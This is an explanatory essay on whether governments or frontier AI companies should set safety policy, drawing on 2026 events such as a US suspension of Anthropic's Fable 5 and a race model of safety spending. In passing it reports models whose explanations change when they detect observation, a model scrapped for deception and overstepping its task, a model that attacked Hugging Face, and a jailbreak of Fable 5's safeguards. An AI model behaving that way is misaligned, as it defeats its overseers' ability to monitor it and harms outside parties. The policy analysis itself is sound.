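# Who should set AI safety policy when governments lack expertise and companies lack incentives

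## The dilemma stated as an argument

AI safety policy sets how much danger from artificial intelligence a society will accept and what the makers of AI must do to keep within that limit. For the most capable systems, the obvious candidates to set this policy are governments and the companies that build the systems. Governments can bind every company by law, but the companies understand the systems better. The companies, however, compete for customers and investors, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

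A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gave examples from eight such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer, a government body or an outside group may run it.

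Alignment evaluations can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, an internal test of computer use put misaligned outcomes at 3.4%, down from 18.8% for an earlier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and the model's explanations changed when it detected that it was being observed. A model that behaved well only under observation would also score well, so someone needs the alignment expertise to judge how far to trust the 3.4% figure.

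A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises all three as strengthening security and tightening controls on release when a model reaches certain levels of capability.

### Four jobs

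"Setting safety policy" covers at least four jobs: choosing how much risk is acceptable, writing the technical requirements (which tests, thresholds, and safeguards), checking that developers comply, and enforcing the rules against those who don't.

Choosing the acceptable level of risk is partly a value judgement about who may expose whom to harm, and for what benefit. Established industries usually start from an explicit method for setting a tolerable level. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These thresholds determine when to add safeguards, but not what chance of disaster is tolerable once they are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 0% for its process of defining risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that the company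 had asked the public or any regulator what level of risk they would accept.

Checking whether a company meets safety requirements is a separate task from writing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes the standards an auditor applies from the level of assurance the audit provides. A very thorough audit could therefore establish with high confidence that a company had met a weak standard.

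Deciding whether to release a new model involves all four jobs, and one company can do them all. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had scored poorly on alignment tests: it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its task. OpenAI had chosen the standard, run the tests, interpreted the results and imposed the outcome on itself. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) agreed with the decision but objected to who had made it. OpenAI also did all four jobs for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's determination that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

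A draft bill that Anthropic took to US lawmakers in October 2026 would divide the same decision. Congress would define the intolerable harm in the statute as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The developer would test its model and publish the findings, independent evaluators would review the model, and the federal government could block the release, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models* describes a letter to California's governor that month in which Anthropic suggested requiring officials to seek a block in court, which would split enforcement between an agency and a judge.

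Governments can also enforce without having written any technical requirement beforehand. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Officials feared that users could get round the models' guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted the ban after the company added safeguards. The government judged the risk too high and had the power to act, and the company supplied the technical fix.

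### The argument

With those terms in hand, the dilemma runs as follows.

1. Good technical rules for frontier AI require knowledge that governments lack.
2. Frontier developers have that knowledge.
3. Competition, together with what developers believe about the risks, leads them to choose less safety than the public would choose.
4. Whoever sets safety policy needs both the knowledge and the incentive to use it for the public.

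Therefore neither governments nor developers, acting alone, should set safety policy.

The conclusion follows even without premise 2. If developers also lacked the knowledge, they would be unfit to decide for two reasons instead of one. Premise 2 is included to explain why anyone considers leaving the decision to developers, and why almost every remedy has to involve them. It also doesn't follow that a partnership would do better, because a badly designed joint body could end up with the government's limited knowledge and the companies' incentives.

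### What would have to be true

Premise 1 holds only if good rules depend on facts held inside the companies, and officials cannot get those facts, or people who can interpret them, at a tolerable cost and speed. Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party knows what the other needs to know and cannot easily find out. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, lists the information a regulator would want, including training data, training techniques and the results of safety evaluations, and observes that all of it is either proprietary or tacit knowledge among staff. Rigid government hiring and pay also make it hard to attract people who could interpret this material if the companies handed it over. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar point about talent in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee,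 published on openparliament.ca. He said that companies pay far more and that correcting the imbalance would take a long time. He added that perhaps five years earlier the companies had published most of their research, so outsiders shared an understanding of how the most advanced systems worked.

Premise 1 is much stronger for some of the four jobs than for others. A legislature can decide without alignment expertise that a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass casualties is too high, but it needs that expertise, its own or somebody else's, to know whether a particular test would reveal the danger. So the premise applies fully to writing technical requirements and checking compliance, but only weakly to choosing the acceptable risk, where officials need an honest estimate of the danger more than the ability to produce one.

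Premise 2 could mean that developers know more than governments, which is hard to dispute, or that they know enough, which is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that AI systems may have capabilities that even their creators don't know about at first. If developers don't know enough, a policy of deferring to them relies on the best-informed party available, but that party may still be badly informed.

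Premise 3 combines two causes that can operate separately: commercial incentives and the belief that the risks are small. A developer that holds back a model for further testing pays for the delay, but much of the harm it averts would have fallen on others (an externality). Meanwhile, its rivals release their models. According to Thomas, the careful company deploys later, loses customers and may lose the investors who fund its next model. Race pressure is the loss a developer expects from being more careful than its rivals, and a simple model of the race shows when it matters most. But a developer convinced that the risks are small will spend little on reducing them even if it has no rivals.

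The premise also requires that the developers' choice differ from the public's, and the public's choice is hard to establish. Thomas cites a figure that 80% of US adults want government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. This indicates a preference for more caution, but not how much risk those adults would accept.

The argument also requires that the forces pushing developers toward caution be too weak to close the gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes those forces are considerable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)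 reports that in the same essay he announced a delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of Anthropic's next model. He called this "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers can therefore sacrifice some of their own interests for safety. This is compatible with Premise 3, which concerns only whether they do as much for safety as the public would want. Amodei himself does not think voluntary restraint is sufficient. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his argument that a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines.

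Premise 4 is the most open to attack. Taken strictly, it requires the same body to have both the knowledge and the incentive, but institutions often separate them. A judge with no medical training decides a malpractice case after hearing doctors for both sides. A decision-maker without expertise does need some way to tell a sound report from a self-serving one, and in the malpractice case the opposing expert provides it. The dilemma therefore depends on whether anything can do this for frontier AI. If something can, premise 4 is too strong, and dividing the four jobs could work.

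The list also omits the assumption that governments have the right incentives and lack only knowledge. *AI regulation is unsafe* denies this. It argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and that no government treats misaligned AI as a serious subject for regulation. The bills now in circulation weaken the second claim, but the general worry still applies, since officials at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The argument's conclusion survives the objection, because a government that lacked both knowledge and incentive would be even less fit to decide alone. The objection is a bigger problem for remedies that work by giving governments more knowledge.

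### Slow law and bad faith

Two other complaints about AI governance sound like this dilemma and call for different remedies.

One is that law moves more slowly than technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Winter and Bullock give a good example in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That cutoff made sense when the legislature passed the bill, but within months DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the cutoff would have taken a new bill, so the remedy is to let an agency update the definition.

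If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the pacing problem would disappear, but the evaluation results and the people able to interpret them would still be inside the companies, and the companies would still be competing. Thomas therefore lists race pressure, information asymmetry and pacing as separate problems. He adds that they compound, because a regulator that starts out knowing less must also learn about each change as it happens.

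The dilemma doesn't depend on the other complaint, that the companies are acting in bad faith and talk about safety to win favour or hinder competitors, though some may be. Thomas describes the race as a collective action problem, in which each company gives up some safety because it cannot count on the others not to. An older paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), cites the related idea that technologies often create risk by shaping "the environment and incentives", a source of harm that is obscured when risks are divided into accidents and misuse. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the big laboratories, told Tom's Hardware that many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held", but still saw a conflict of interest.

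Sincerity is therefore a poor test of whether to give someone authority. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company was leading the race he proposed to slow. A commentary in Lawfare advised policymakers to weigh Amodei's views while remembering that he has "significant skin in the game". Both treat him as knowledgeable but with a stake in the outcome. A more virtuous executive in his position would have the same stake.

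### The usual ways out

One response is to give governments, which already have authority, the knowledge they lack. Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on heavy regulation while they build the capacity to regulate competently. Companies would have to report to a federal agency on their models, the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers, and governments would test models themselves and subsidise independent testers. Because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, Winter and Bullock think the work must start before anyone is sure it is needed, and that governments should spend almost without limit on it. The plan is aimed at premise 1, and it depends on governments using what they learn in the public interest.

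Another response is to change the incentives of those who already have the knowledge. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, or carry insurance against it, they would have more financial reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines this approach for an industry in which it finds that short-term competition conflicts with long-term safety. Thomas proposes instead that Congress require every frontier developer to join one rule-making body under a federal agency, so that no company would lose ground by meeting a standard its rivals could ignore. These proposals target premise 3 but leave much of the technical judgement with the industry or its insurers.

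Some proposals would rely on third parties for expertise. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Supporters expect these auditors to be closer to the technology than any agency could be. But *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees takes on some of the developer's incentives as well as its knowledge.

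## What governments do not know, and what happens when they act anyway

Licensed private auditors would have less appeal if officials could judge frontier models themselves. Premise 1 of the argument is that they can't, because good technical rules require knowledge that governments lack. But a government can lack knowledge in three different ways. A developer may keep information private, the people able to interpret the information may work for somebody else, or nobody may know the answer, even inside the companies.

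The remedies differ too. A government can demand a private document, and it can hire a skilled person if it has the money and makes the job attractive. But it can't demand or hire its way to a reliable test for alignment, because nobody has invented one yet.

### Facts inside the companies

A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, how the model did on internal tests, and what people, including its own staff, use it for. In June 2026, the US government restricted one such model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic said it kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. An official without those records would struggle to tell how often such attempts succeed.

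Law can close this gap more directly than the other two, since a legislature can make a company hand over files. Federal testers in the United States have relied on companies' consent instead. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's testing centre, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft followed, but the Commerce Department removed the description of them from its website in May 2026 without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The companies have no legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

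After its dispute with the government, Anthropic offered more access in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to let government testers examine its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to assign technical staff to help them, notify officials of serious bypasses, and share its reports on malicious use before publishing them. These promises are valuable, but they cover only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and the company can withdraw them.

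Compulsory disclosure also has limits. Officials who don't know which facts matter will ask the wrong questions, and a company can answer those truthfully without telling them much. Some facts emerge late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that makes AI tools, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. No report filed before the attack could have mentioned it, so to be useful, a duty to disclose would have to last as long as the company runs the model.

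### Skill that works elsewhere

Somebody in government has to be able to read the files, and in the United States that job falls mainly to the Commerce Department's small testing centre. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its duties more or less unchanged. It would still evaluate models, help industry develop voluntary standards, and coordinate testing with other agencies. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

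The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. Either way the budget is small. The centre's British counterpart, UK AISI, has roughly six to eight times as much money and more than three times the staff.

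Low funding makes it harder for the centre to compete on pay. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", limited spells in government before they return to industry. This might work for a field whose knowledge dates quickly, since each new arrival would bring recent experience from a laboratory. But testers would also regularly assess companies they had just left or hoped to join.

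Testing takes computing power too. Anthropic has promised the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, without giving an amount. The offer would relieve a shortage, but testers who need the developer's computers also need its goodwill, which makes it awkward for them to report bad results.

Governments can still attract some experts. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI and now heads AI safety at the centre. A $10 million budget was enough to hire at least some people with the relevant skill, but the centre has lacked scale and stable leadership.

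The government caused some of that instability itself. On the first day of Trump's second term, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, a category that includes most new civil servants. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House and now has a tie to OpenAI, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that nearly all of the institute's staff were on probation. The administration softened the suggestion and the staff kept their jobs. But any government body set up to study a new technology will consist mostly of recent hires, so its staff will be unusually easy to dismiss.

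Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. He had the background that governments supposedly can't recruit, but the White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer reports that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Low pay can't explain the vacancy, since Burns had accepted the job. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him.

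### Questions nobody can answer yet

Even with more staff and more documents, the government would still lack good answers to some of the most important questions, such as how to tell whether an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) has behaved safely. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, says there is still no standard process for this, even for something as simple as booking a flight. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November 2026), he explained that older tests checked only the final result, so an agent passed if it booked the right flight. But the agent might have made a huge mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by examining every step.

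Examining every step is harder when the model's account of those steps is unreliable. GPT-6 Astra's explanations changed when it detected that it was being observed, so even a complete record of its written reasoning could mislead a tester. A government that hired OpenAI's whole testing team would gain people who understand this problem well but have not solved it.

Governments face a similar uncertainty about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity, so developers don't know which to fix first and governments don't know when to act. The company also thinks that making any model completely resistant is probably impossible. If so, a rule requiring perfect safeguards would amount to a ban, and a more lenient rule would need a way to determine which failures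 are tolerable.

Governments' ignorance is no reason to hand the decision to developers when everyone shares it. Shared ignorance weakens premise 2, which credits developers with the necessary knowledge. Developers may still be the most likely to make progress, partly because they see how millions of users behave. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argues that you can't "purely think your way to safety", and that companies have to release models to learn which guardrails work. His argument is reasonable for guardrails that merely annoy people, but less convincing for irreversible harms, because the first useful evidence might come from the disaster.

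Secrecy prolongs the shared ignorance. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. When a testing body publishes nothing, outside researchers can't find the errors in its methods or build on its findings, though there may be good security reasons to withhold details of a dangerous capability.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The events of June 2026 show how a government behaves when all three gaps exist at once. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that provided for classified benchmarks and a voluntary government review of up to 30 days. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as a way for government and industry to collaborate voluntarily on releasing frontier models.

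A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests too, as a safety margin, so a user who got past them might obtain only something that was never very dangerous.

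Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but this claim comes only from Anthropic's side.

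Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the warning to the administration. The information that moved the government to act therefore came from an outside company with the skill to probe the model and direct access to senior officials, rather than from the developer or the government's own testers.

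At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

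Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined them for a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, even though it is the version with more safeguards. Officials may have been worried mainly about who was using the models, which would explain the decision, because they could vet a short list of American organisations but not the public.

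Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote in his letter that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

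The administration showed the same caution toward OpenAI, but without issuing an order. It asked the company to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI complied, announcing on 26 June that the model would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limit a short-term step, but objected that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The administration later approved a wider release.

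### The government's reasons

Lutnick justified the order on the grounds that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. According to Mondaq, he cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

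Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It named a type of risk, in language close to that of the regulation, but gave no facts to show why this model posed it.

Some reporting suggested that officials also acted partly because they feared that a China-linked group with access to Mythos might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. If the account is true, the government knew something relevant about the model's users that the developer did not, which is the reverse of the information asymmetry in premise 1. Intelligence agencies exist to find out such things, and a developer that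 sets its own safety policy may have to do so without their information.

The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" in responding to the reported vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust and led to the controls. Officials who depend on a company's account of its own product have few options once they stop believing that account and can't quickly check it, and one of those options is to stop the product.

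Officials could draw further support from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had described Mythos as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had held back an earlier version from general release for that reason. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so keeping those abilities from the public depended on its safeguards. Anthropic had also predicted that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Three days after launch, a respected partner reported getting past the safeguards. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that this convinced officials that serious jailbreaks were close.

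### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed no abilities unique to Fable 5. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a safety margin, but had not gained access to its dangerous abilities.

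Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, because it had filed confidentially to go public less than two weeks before the order. But others share its reading. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and considered it defensive research, and CyberScoop judged that the capabilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. No comparable public evidence suggests that the bypass unlocked something new.

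Anthropic also objected to the process, saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That follows if every model has some narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic believes. The company didn't dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a statute to govern how.

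Lawyers also questioned whether export controls applied to Fable 5. The controls cover the transfer of goods, software or technical information to a foreign person. Fable 5's customers send requests and receive answers, but the model stays on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access, according to The Straits Times, and one said that the department had never before used its emerging-technology power in this way. The order was also poorly suited to preventing cybercrime because it was aimed at foreign nationals, and some criminals are American. It became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not check nationality.

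### Ignorance, missing rules or reasonable caution

One explanation for the episode is that the government lacked the skill to judge what it had heard. Ball takes roughly this view, writing in Hyperdimensional that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience, and that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period. His post opens with a disclaimer that none of it is OpenAI's view, but OpenAI's own model was under restriction when he wrote it. Two sources familiar with CAISI, however, told Transformer that it had carried on testing frontier models as before.

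CAISI's role in the settlement is evidence that the government had some technical capacity. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is the company's wording, and outsiders cannot check it against the researchers' own because CAISI had stopped publishing assessments. Still, the government had people who could test the improved safeguards in under three weeks. They also seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline.

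But these people had little influence. Fall reportedly briefed officials on the model's technical capabilities, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI played a minor part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

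Hiring more people would not have fixed this by itself. A government can employ excellent testers and still decide without them if no rule requires officials to consult them or to explain decisions that go against their findings.

The missing standard explains more. Ball's sharpest complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a release. Officials without a standard will tend to refuse, because they can't point to any requirement that the company has met. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, told CyberScoop that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The missing standard also fits the similar restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks after the June order. Hostility to Anthropic can't easily account for that restriction, though it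 might account for the June order on its own.

Anthropic has since started drafting a standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack would require, and how easily someone could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first of these. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its own incidents score, although Amazon, whose researchers raised the alarm, is also helping to write the standard. Someone would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown, which is a choice about acceptable risk.

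The suspension may also have been a reasonable precaution. Suspending a model is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. The expected harm prevented is the damage from a serious cyberattack multiplied by how much the model's availability raises the probability of one. If other public models offer the same help, the bypass that Amazon found adds almost nothing to that probability. Officials could answer that they were worried about the next bypass, which might be much worse, and that a serious attack would do enough damage to justify caution while they investigated.

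This is a decent argument for a pause of a few days. It gets weaker with time, because testers can soon compare Fable 5 with older models, and the pause does more harm the longer it lasts. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so 18 days is a substantial part of the period when a model earns the most. Defenders who wanted to use the models to fix software also lost access. Whether the full 18 days were justified depends on what officials knew about foreign users, which they have not published.

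On the available evidence, the lack of a standard did more damage than the lack of skill. Premise 1 is still true in a narrower form. The US government had some of the knowledge it needed, but too little, and it had no dependable way to use that knowledge in decisions.

### The testing centre after June

The government has not clearly strengthened that connection since. Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who leads the centre's parent institute, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's public reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that a developer may prefer a competent tester to an unpredictable one.

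The centre may get more money. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write it into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to raise the amount because the centre's exact needs weren't yet clear. Transformer also cites a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself oblige officials to follow the centre's advice.

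The administration has meanwhile moved its AI testers closer to the president. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, two former officials had told AP that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

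Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. It might also fix what went wrong in June, when the testers' results hardly affected the outcome. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Both could be right, because the officials best placed to act on a test result also have the most reason to want a convenient one. Publishing the assessments would let outsiders compare what the testers found with what the government did, but by early November the centre had not resumed publishing them.

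## How competition reduces a company's reason to spend on safety

A company can know far more about its models than any official and still spend too little on safety. Premise 3 of the argument is that frontier developers do this, partly because they compete. A developer with no rivals would also have a reason to underspend, and competition strengthens that reason.

### Harm that falls on other people

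Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected damage, so society should want it. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage and other people would bear the rest (the externality), the precaution saves the developer only $5 million, and a company that cares only about profit will skip it.

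Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that buyers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it or refuse it. The prospect of losing sales gives a company a reason to protect its customers, but less reason to protect bystanders. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers.

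AI makes the problem worse in several ways. Most customers can't judge a model's safety, just as airline passengers can't judge aviation software, and waiting to see which models fail is a poor plan if a failure might be irreversible. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are hard to trace to any one company. Others could be so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of liability gives it no extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a typical market failure. Its example is AI-generated intimate imagery made without the subject's consent, which harms somebody who may never have used the product.

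A big enough disaster would also ruin the developer and its customers, which limits the externality. Askell and colleagues point out that a company might still give that risk too little weight. They also think people at AI companies care about more than profit, and they treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case.

### Adding a rival

A company undervalues each safety precaution because some of the harm it would prevent falls on others. Competition gives the company a further reason to skip the precaution. If taking it means losing a lead over rivals, the company may lose sales, as well as data and staff that it can't easily win back.

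If one company drops some of its testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to drop some of theirs. The companies may all end up in the same relative positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

Many industries compete hard without neglecting safety. Drug companies want to reach the market first, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for much of the harm from unsafe products. On this view, competition reduces safety most where companies don't pay for most of the harm they cause, as may be the case for AI developers.

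### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this race to the bottom as a short mathematical model. A journal version appeared in 2016, and later work on AI races often starts from the model.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

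The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins, but if μ is close to 0, a small cut is enough to overtake almost anyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Two companies that like each other could still have high enmity in this sense if the winner would take the whole market.

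When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all the teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level s, so each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. One team could then lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The team's chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Either winner would succeed with probability s, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, and the team gains ε × se/μ.
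- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway. In that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n.

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is greater than the cost. It stops when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne),

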